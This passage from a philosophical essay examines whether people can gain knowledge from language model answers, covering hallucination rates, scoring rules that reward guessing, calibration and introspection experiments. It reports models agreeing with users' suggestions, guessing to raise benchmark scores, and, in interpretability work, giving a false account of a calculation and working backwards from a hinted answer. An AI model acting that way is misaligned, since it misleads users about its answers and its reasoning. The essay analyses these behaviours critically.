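One question was about a minor composer, and the model gave the same date however the user worded it. That answer belongs to the first, third and fourth rows, so we could call it 91, 20 or 90 per cent reliable. "Vienna" belongs to the first two rows and is very reliable by either measure. We therefore can't usefully say how reliable the model is without specifying which kind of answers we mean.

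Some evidence supports the fourth row. For *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (2024), Jacomy and Borra asked several models in 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people from Wikipedia's lists for France, Japan, Ethiopia and Portland, Oregon, wording each question in 32 slightly different ways. GPT-4, the best of them, was right 54.4 per cent of the time. When all 32 wordings produced the same date, it was right 90.8 per cent of the time. Models also tended to be more consistent about people whose Wikipedia pages had more readers. But Falcon-7B, a smaller model, was perfectly consistent about twenty people and right about only one of them.

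These models are old, and current ones would no doubt do better. The method still shows how a listener can find a narrower class of answers than "birth dates", if someone has checked how well consistency predicts correctness for the model she is using.

### Whether right answers are right by accident

Developers train a model first to predict text and then to produce answers that graders reward. Neither task is the same as producing true answers, so one might suspect that a model's true answers are true only by luck.

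For well-known facts this suspicion is mistaken. Broersen points out that if the facts had been different, models would have said different things. If Austria had moved its capital to Graz a century ago, people would have written "Graz", and a model trained on their writing would answer "Graz". This is close to Nozick's condition for knowledge, that the knower wouldn't have held the belief had it been false. The condition doesn't hold for everything people often write, because some popular claims are false and a model can repeat those just as readily. It also doesn't hold for a capital that moved last month, unless the model can look it up.

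It also fails for many obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. If one of those dates had been correct, the model would have been right in the same way William was about the coin.

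Their explanation of the difference doesn't depend on errors in the training text. It goes roughly like this:

1. Imagine sorting plausible statements into true and false ones. Learning from examples helps with spelling, which has patterns. It hardly helps with birthdays, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays tells you nothing about the next person's.
2. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this sorting. We count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability.
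3. If the sorting goes badly, the model must be giving too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones. In either case, a model whose probabilities broadly match the frequencies in its training text will end up producing falsehoods.

The exact result, for a model fresh from predicting text, is

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

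where the sorting test consists half of valid statements and half of random false ones, and δ measures one way in which the model's probabilities fail to match the text. For birthdays the middle term is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from a related result. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are a guide to how many never appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. Country capitals appear again and again, so the rule predicts no particular errors about them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong.

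A reliabilist can reasonably count well-documented facts separately from obscure ones, because how often a fact appeared in the training text helps to explain how a model came to answer correctly. The barn façades gave no similar reason to draw a line at the county boundary, which has nothing to do with how a man recognises barns. The line between well-documented and obscure facts is still vague, and a user usually can't tell which side of it her question falls on.

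None of this makes falsehoods inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer such claims with a counterexample, a system that uses a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would leave most questions unanswered but never state a falsehood. It would also be poor at predicting text, which is the aim of the first stage of training.

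Later training can make a model more truthful, but it can also reward agreement, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a user writes that she thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. We could test whether it was right by accident by asking again and suggesting Sydney. If the model agrees with that too, its first answer depended on what the user said rather than on which city is the capital.

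But working for graders doesn't always make success accidental. A student who cares only about marks can still learn geography if the examiner checks the answers against an atlas. It depends on whether the grader rewards true answers or merely agreeable and confident ones, and whether it rewards leaving a question blank.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models don't reward admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a model that doesn't know a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point if it guesses a date and no chance if it declines. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance.

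For example, of two small OpenAI models, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini (24 per cent to 22) but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school examinations, which is to take points away for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

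p − (1 − p)L.

This is more than 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when they are more than t likely to be right should therefore set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, that is 0.75/0.25, so a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) The table gives the average score for answering:

| Chance of being right | Mistakes cost 0 | Mistakes cost 1 (t = 0.5) | Mistakes cost 3 (t = 0.75) | Mistakes cost 9 (t = 0.9) |
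|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a guess is worth making even when it is very unlikely to be right. But a model that is 60 per cent likely to be right should decline to answer if a mistake loses it 3 points.

The size of the penalty for mistakes can reverse a ranking. On 100 questions from AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 68 points and Gemini 4 Carbon 59 with no penalty for mistakes. With a 3-point penalty for each mistake, the same answers would give Fable about 2 points and Carbon about 45. Artificial Analysis itself deducts one point for each mistake.

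Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust. When they stated it in their 2026 study, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

The same study tested a simple way of reducing mistakes. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. On the ordinary version of SimpleQA, this reduced the share of questions Gemini 3 Pro got wrong from 28 per cent to 9, and the share it got right from 71 per cent to 61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the change. For a listener it would have been a clear improvement, because the share of the model's answers that were right rose from about 72 per cent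 to 87.

This shows that accuracy scores could discourage developers from making models more reliable, but not how much of the problem they have caused. OpenAI accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about the rewards used in training, where the link is more direct. If those rewards favour long and confident answers over accurate ones, training will push a model to make up detailed answers.

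Giving models access to the web helps, but grading by accuracy still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

### The teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

Besides asking how reliable a model's answers are, a listener may wonder how she could learn anything from a speaker that doesn't itself know what it asserts. On a traditional view of testimony, a speaker passes on knowledge much as a person passes on a bucket of water, so she must have the knowledge before she can give it to anyone else.

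The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued against this view with the example of Stella, a primary-school teacher who believes on religious grounds that evolutionary theory is false. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks her duty as a teacher is to present what the evidence supports. After consulting good books and preparing careful notes, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey says that the pupils now know this, but Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. In Lackey's view, the pupils can learn this from Stella because her *statement* is reliable, whatever she believes.

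This suggests that a person could learn Austria's capital from a model even if the model has no beliefs. But defenders of the bucket view can reply that the biologists who wrote Stella's books did know, and that their knowledge reached the pupils through her. On this reading, a speaker can pass on knowledge they lack as long as an earlier source had it. Models usually meet this weaker requirement when they answer questions about capitals, since many people who wrote about Vienna knew it was the capital. But if a model works out something that no earlier person knew, such as the product of two long numbers, the listener could learn it from the model's word only on Lackey's explanation.

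On either reading, it also matters that Stella, unlike a model, says what she says because the evidence supports it, and would change her lesson if the textbooks changed for good reason. A different teacher might tell each class whatever its parents want to hear, and teach evolution in a year when the parents happen to favour it. Her pupils would end up with the same true belief, but it seems wrong to say that they would know it. A model that agrees with whatever its user suggests is like this second teacher. Lackey's example therefore removes one objection to learning from models, but it doesn't show that we can learn from models that are unreliable on the point in question.

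### Testimony or instrument reading

Stella's pupils probably never considered how reliable she was. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether listeners need to. Thomas Reid thought we are right to trust what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, while David Hume held that we trust other people's word because experience has shown that it is usually true. If a model's answer is testimony, someone who agrees with Reid might say that a user may trust it by default. If it is more like a reading on an instrument, the user would seem to need some reason to think the instrument works.

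Several of the arguments about assertion favour the second description. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for instance, consider a model's outputs meaningless but allow that people can even gain knowledge from them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a different reason. Testimony normally involves a speaker who takes responsibility for what she says and a hearer who trusts her under shared rules. A model trained on text has inherited "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because it has learned from what people tell one another but can't be held responsible for what it says as a speaker can.

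Those products might still lend its answers some support. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* holds that they do so only if the corrections people made to one another's claims survive in what the model learned. Corrections about Austria's capital surely have, since anyone who wrote "Salzburg" would soon have been corrected. The paper also predicts that training will preserve the general style of a practice better than who said something or what later cast doubt on it. A model might then write a convincing obituary with the wrong dates.

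The same paper attributes a more sceptical suggestion to Ruyant, that chatbot answers are props in a game of make-believe. An answer may be correct in the game but false about the world. Even if this is right, a listener can still learn facts from a chatbot, just as people learn real geography from detective novels. But readers need some way to tell which streets the novelist invented, and a model's user needs some way to tell which of its claims are made up.

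The comparison with instruments also has a weakness, because a model will answer questions about nearly anything, with very different rates of success, and a small change of wording can change the answer. A household thermometer measures one thing, and its reading doesn't depend on how a question is worded. Knowing that "the model is reliable" is therefore much less useful than knowing that a thermometer is. A person's hesitation, or a vague answer such as "some time in autumn", can help a listener judge how far to trust them, but a model can give an invented date as precisely and fluently as a real one.

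Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, takes two conditions from the philosophy of testimony. For words to be evidence of something, they must refer to it, and it must have helped to cause them. Šekrst applies them to what models say about their own minds, but they also apply to other answers. When a model says that Vienna is the capital of Austria, that fact helped to cause the writing that led the model to say so. When a model makes up a composer's birth date, the composer's birth did not help to cause the answer, even if the date happens to be right.

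Suppose a woman writing a concert programme asks a model for Austria's capital and for the birth date of an obscure Austrian composer. Both answers are right, and the second comes from an obituary in the training text. She believes both because she believes whatever the model tells her.

If reliability is measured on questions about capital cities, her belief about Vienna looks like knowledge to a reliabilist. Her belief about the composer is more like that of the man looking at the only real barn in a county full of fake ones. The composer's birth caused the obituary, and the obituary caused the answer, but the model would have given her an invented date for most composers this obscure, and she would have believed that too. Calling the answer testimony doesn't improve her position. Trusting testimony by default is reasonable only if there is no reason for doubt, and models' record of errors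 on obscure facts gives a reason to anyone who has heard of it. Someone who hasn't heard of it may be blameless in trusting the date, but she is still lucky that it is right.

Sellars would also require her to know that this model's answers to this kind of question are good signs of the truth, and to be able to say why. That is easy for the capital, since she has probably checked similar answers before. For the composer, the published scores aren't enough, because they are averages over other questions. How sure she needs to be also depends on how bad a mistake would be for her, and the examiner's rule applies here too. If printing a wrong date would do three times as much harm as printing the right one would do good, and leaving it out would do neither, she should print it only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

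She can check the answer by asking the question in several ways, although even when GPT-4 gave the same date every time, it was wrong about one time in ten. It would be better to ask the model for a source and read it. If the source is a parish register or a good biography, she can then know the composer's birth date without relying on the model for anything except finding the source.

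## Whether a language model can recognise its own reliability

The woman writing the concert programme could also ask the model how sure it is of the composer's birth date. If it answers "about 90 per cent", that answer might depend on an internal state that differs between dates the model has learned and dates it is making up. Or the model might only have learned that people often say something like 90 per cent when asked how sure they are. It isn't obvious that either would satisfy Sellars, who requires a speaker to know that her reports are reliable indicators and to have evidence for this.

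### Four achievements

"Recognising one's own reliability" can mean at least four things, which the mill helps to keep apart:

| | The woman in the mill | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| An internal signal that tracks accuracy | She feels uneasy about skeins she is likely to get wrong | Its internal activity differs between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong |
| Behaviour guided by the signal | She puts those skeins aside | It declines to answer those questions |
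| Accurate stated confidence | She is right about 80 per cent of the skeins she says she is "80 per cent sure" of | It is right about 80 per cent of the answers it gives at "80 per cent" |
| Knowledge of reliability, with evidence | She knows how often her calls are right because the foreman told her | It knows how often its answers of this kind are right, and can say what shows this |

The recognition condition requires a speaker to know, on the basis of evidence, that she is reliable. The woman's unease and her habit of putting skeins aside are only know-how, which Sellars doesn't accept as a substitute. Stated confidence comes closer, but she could be right about 80 per cent of the skeins she is "80 per cent sure" of without ever having compared her confidence with her results. She would then be judging her own reliability accurately without knowing it.

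A speaker can also have the knowledge Sellars requires without any internal signal. If a model learns from a proper test that it gets 99 per cent of capital cities right, it could know that its answers about capitals are reliable, even if nothing inside it distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones.

The other achievements still matter, because a signal or an accurate statement of confidence could pick out a much narrower class of answers than "capital cities". They might also satisfy someone who finds Sellars's requirement too strict. Nagel's work suggested a weaker one, that a speaker's confidence vary with her accuracy, which a model could meet without knowing anything about its record.

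### Familiar names

There is good evidence that models have internal signals related to what they know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a technique that describes a network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Some of these patterns depended on whether the model recognised the athlete or film in a question. The researchers found them using a model trained only to predict text, but the same patterns affected whether the chat version refused to answer, so later training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

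Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, part of the network pushes the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" patterns of activity suppress this default and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't have this effect, so the model declines to say what sport he plays. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" patterns artificially, the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess, which shows that these patterns affect whether the model answers.

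Whether the model declines to answer seems to depend on whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the answer, as if the woman in the mill felt uneasy only about yarn from suppliers she had never heard of. Anthropic found that the model sometimes recognises a name, knows nothing else about the person, and makes something up because the familiar name has suppressed its tendency to decline. This could easily happen with a minor composer whose name appears in dozens of concert listings but whose birth date appears in only one obituary.

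Some newer models decline much more selectively. Gemini 4 Carbon declined 37 per cent of the questions on Artificial Analysis's test and was right about 93 per cent of the time when it answered. If it had declined at random, it would have got about 93 per cent of the whole test right by answering everything. That is implausible, since Claude Fable 5.1, which declined far fewer questions, got 68 per cent. But a model may have a signal of its own reliability and use it badly, which could be why the models that Kalai and colleagues tested kept guessing when wrong answers were heavily penalised.

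### Stated confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. To measure it, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of its answers right when it states 90 per cent confidence, and 50 per cent right when it states 60 per cent confidence. Its average calibration error across the two groups is ten percentage points.

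A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right. If it had stated 24 per cent confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated on that test, but its stated confidence would not have helped anyone decide which answers to believe. Researchers therefore also measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

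Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied both abilities in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, especially when the prompt included sample questions with answers, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

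Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer open questions and then judge whether the proposed answer was true. The models gave "True" a higher probability for right answers than for wrong ones, and this probability separated the two better when the model was shown several of its other attempts at the same question. But this is a judgement about the world, not about the model. They note that a model in this set-up can't distinguish words it wrote from words somebody else supplied, so it judges its own answer much as it would judge anyone else's.

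Their third experiment came closer to self-knowledge. They trained models to predict, from a question alone, how likely the models were to answer it correctly. The models did this well for the kind of question they were trained on. A model trained on trivia could also partly predict which arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems it would get right, but its probabilities for these were poorly calibrated.

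Such a model might have learned only which questions are hard for everybody. The woman in the mill might likewise know that dark skeins are difficult without knowing that she is unusually bad at turquoise. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had been trained on different texts. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so at least a little of what each had learned was about itself.

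A user normally sees a sentence such as "I'm about 90 per cent sure" rather than any of these probabilities. Keeling and Street distinguish asking a model for its confidence from reading a probability off its output, and the two methods may not agree. They also cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues' warning that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

A model that imitated experts by writing "probably" where they do would be expressing how well established a fact is among experts, rather than how well the model has learned it. The two mostly match for capital cities. But a composer's biographers have no doubt about his birth date, so a model that copied their tone would state a date without hesitation even if it had invented it.

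### What models report about their own workings

A language model may not be able to judge how far to trust an answer from its own account of how it produced it, because that account can be wrong. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding.

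Nobody in the dispute requires a speaker to know how her capacity works, so the model could be wrong about how it adds two-digit numbers and still meet the recognition condition by knowing that it adds them well. The mistake would matter if the model cited carrying the 1 as evidence of its reliability, since that evidence would be false.

Anthropic found a more worrying mismatch when it asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate. The model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. They could have missed it, because their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes. There is better evidence from tests in which they gave the model a hint about the answer. It sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested result. In the addition case the model gave the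 wrong account of a good method. Here it made a guess look like a calculation, so a reader who judges an answer by its working would trust it far too much.

Other experiments test whether models can report anything about their internal states correctly. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the experimenter records the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adds it to the model's activity. The experimenter tells the model that someone may have injected a "thought" and asks whether it detects one. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

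Lindsey requires more of introspection than a correct answer. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to is correct but isn't introspecting. The answer must depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not get it simply by reading its own earlier words. The model must also register the state rather than just say what the state makes it likely to say, though the evidence that models do this is indirect.

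Sellars's condition doesn't require introspection in this sense. The woman in the mill learns from the foreman's results that she is reliable, without learning anything about what goes on in her head. A model's claim to be good at capitals could similarly rest on test results. But if its developers had trained it to say "I am reliable about capitals" without giving it any reason to think so, its claim would be no better supported than a belief based on a horoscope.

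Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. The percentages for detection and naming come from whichever layer of the network gave the highest rate, and leave out garbled answers:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
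| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claimed an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 trials | 0 of 50 trials |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrongly what the experimenters had injected, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, most often apples. If they could tell what had been injected, even their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but do not reliably detect what it is.

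Even the detection figures may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes. In one of the settings where Qwen's reports looked most convincing, injecting a concept also made it claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In the same setting, it said yes 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

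The models may also detect more than they report. On many trials where they denied detecting anything, the balance between "yes" and "no" in the middle of the network had shifted towards "yes" by a factor of ten to a thousand, but later layers suppressed the shift. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found that detection was strongest when models answered as trained assistants, and that it seems to come largely from the training that follows text prediction. A model's reports about itself therefore depend on how its developers trained it to talk as well as on what is happening inside it.

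The ability to notice disturbances might eventually help a model recognise when its answers are going wrong. But these experiments disturb the network artificially, and a model that invents a composer's birth date may be working normally.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find which parts of its own activity a model can report. For each word, they calculated the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to use that word now or later. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part made from these patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When the researchers changed this part from soccer to rugby, the model tended to report rugby. Across many such trials, these changes put the new concept among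 the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for equally large changes to the remainder.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part of its activity. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

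Gurnee and colleagues count simple factual recall among the tasks that can run without the reportable part, so the model may produce "Vienna" by a process it can't describe. Some information enters the reportable part when a question calls for it. The model can break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing there, but if someone asks how long a line is, a number appears and determines the answer. Asking a model how sure it is might similarly bring a signal of accuracy into the reportable part, though an experiment on counting characters doesn't show that it does.

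### A speaker that doesn't remember its lessons

Sellars's Jones can cite remembered occasions when he said "green" and the thing was green, so his training also left him with evidence that he is reliable. A language model has no such memories of its training. It may be able to recite some of the text, but it can't recall getting the next word wrong and being corrected.

Published test results could replace the missing memories. The woman in the mill doesn't remember thousands of individual skeins, and relies on what the foreman told her. If she can rely on his word, it is hard to see why a model couldn't rely on its testers' reports. It would then know about its own reliability only from what others had told it, which is also how people know their own dates of birth.

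Developers test a model after training it, so its training text will usually contain, at best, results for earlier models, which may be more or less reliable than it is. To use its own results, the model would have to look them up or find them in its instructions, and it would need to know which model it was. The results must also cover the kind of question it is answering, since a score on obscure birth dates is weak evidence of how reliably it names capitals.

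Sellars might still object that he asks for particular facts, and an average is not one. We could then give the model a hundred questions about capital cities, have a program mark the answers against an atlas, and leave the marked answers in the conversation. The model could cite every one of them, whereas most adults remember almost nothing about learning the colour words. It would lose this evidence when the conversation ended, unless the system saved a record. The lack of memory therefore comes from how people usually set up these systems, and developers could remedy it.

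Jacomy and Borra are more pessimistic. They conclude from their experiment on birth dates that models can know things but have no self-knowledge. A person is often aware of what she doesn't know, but a model's ignorance shows only in inconsistent answers, and the model is unaware of it. They call this an "unknown unknown". However, their prompts asked the models to complete a sentence with a date in a fixed format, which left little room for expressing doubt. And a model that receives each wording separately can't compare its conflicting answers. The answer-twice method that Kalai and colleagues tested shows that a model can use its own inconsistency as evidence if its answers are brought together for comparison.

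### One report vouching for another

A model's statement that it is reliable about capital cities comes from the same network as its answers about them, so anyone who doubted the answers would seem to have just as much reason to doubt the statement. A model's vouching for itself may be like the woman in the mill marking her own ten skeins.

The objection is most serious if the same thing causes a model's mistakes and its confidence in them. A familiar name can lead a model to invent an answer. If it also leads the model to say it is sure, asking "Are you sure?" will be useless in the cases where the user most needs a warning. That familiarity has both effects is a conjecture, but it is probably true in some cases.

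Still, a self-report can be worth something if someone has checked reports of that kind from outside. Suppose that a tester marks a thousand answers from a model that adds "sure" or "not sure" to each one:

| The model adds (invented figures) | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| "Not sure" | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 690 | 69% |

A user who knows these results can take "sure" as a good sign that an answer of this kind is right. The tester's marking, which could have turned out differently, is what supports the model's assurance. A user who doesn't know the results has no such reason to trust the answer, even though the model says the same word to her. If the model has the results, it can rely on them too.

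The results hold only for the kind of question tested. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia gave poor estimates for arithmetic and code. Similarly, a model that is usually correct about geography when it outputs "sure" might output the word just as often about drug doses but be correct less often.

A model can also check an answer by a method that doesn't share the original weakness. It can run a program to multiply two numbers, or look for the composer in a parish register. John found out that the tie was blue in this way, by looking at it outside instead of again under the same lamp. Having a model judge several of its own attempts is a partial check. The attempts give the model new information, but if the network has learned a popular falsehood, they may all repeat it.

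People can't check their own faculties without relying on some of them either, as Sellars conceded. But we discover mistakes throughout the day through other people and ordinary objects, often without anyone meaning to correct us, and we remember some of the corrections. Someone who regularly mistook blue for green would soon be corrected. During use, a model receives a correction only if a user or a program points out a mistake, and it usually retains the correction only until the conversation ends.

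### People misdescribe themselves too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their own judgements, and give plausible explanations instead. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to the models they studied, which could detect that something had happened to them and then generated a made-up account of what it was.

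If people are this bad at explaining themselves, it would be unfair to fault a language model for its explanation about carrying the 1 and excuse the shoppers for theirs. The recognition condition applies equally to both, since it does not concern how the speaker's capacity works.

The shoppers didn't know that position was affecting their preferences, so they also didn't know that those preferences were a poor guide to quality. If the pair on the right really had been better made, they would have been right by luck. Sellars can deny that they would have known it was better and still accept that they knew what colour the stockings were. So the condition excludes some human judgements, as it probably should, but not all of them.

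The answer needn't be the same for all of a model's statements. A model might have good evidence that it is reliable about two-digit sums and none that it is reliable about the cosines of large numbers. But comparing models with people could lead us to overestimate how well models recognise their own reliability. A person who says "I carried the 1" usually learned the words together with the method, whereas the model learned them from people who used a method that it doesn't use. It may have learned some of what it says about how sure it is in a similar way.

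### Trusting a proof and trusting its author

A speaker's record gives us a reason to trust her word. If she also gives reasons for what she says and we can check them, her record may not matter.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents ten results that each solve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. They came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and proofs of all ten results in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The proofs contain no uses of "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing step in Lean.

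In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether proofs like these are correct without expert review. In October 2026 the company released another collection of mathematical manuscripts. Some have machine-checked proofs, but readers of the others face the same difficulty.

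A reader who runs the checker on a Lean proof gets a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. She has to trust the checker, but people can test that separately from the model. She also has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the English one, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. The theorem is like Sellars's "2 + 2 = 4" in that the reason to believe it doesn't depend on who states it. Sellars wrote the recognition condition for statements like "This is green", and it doesn't apply to a theorem whose proof is available.

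Likewise, a model that has a proof and has run the checker has a reason to believe the theorem, and it needn't know anything about its record in mathematics. Without the checker, its reliability matters again, because a long argument has many steps where it could make a mistake. An author who gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps without a mistake.

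A reader who can't follow an unchecked manuscript has to rely on the author's record, and ten published successes don't show her how often the author fails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results, but doesn't say how many other problems it spent that much on without getting a solution. This omission doesn't affect the ten theorems, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it.

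How far to trust the model's next unchecked proof could depend on how it failed on other problems. Suppose it had tried 200 problems and solved ten. If it had admitted defeat on the other 190, every proof it claimed would have been correct. If it had instead produced convincing but mistaken proofs for those 190, only 5 per cent of its claimed proofs would have been correct. OpenAI could have published the same ten results in either case.

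Most questions people ask language models are unlike mathematical ones. A model that looks at a photograph of a tie and answers "green" can't prove its answer. It could say that the photograph shows the tie in daylight, but, as with McDowell's good light, that is a reason to trust the model about colours rather than a reason to think the tie is green.
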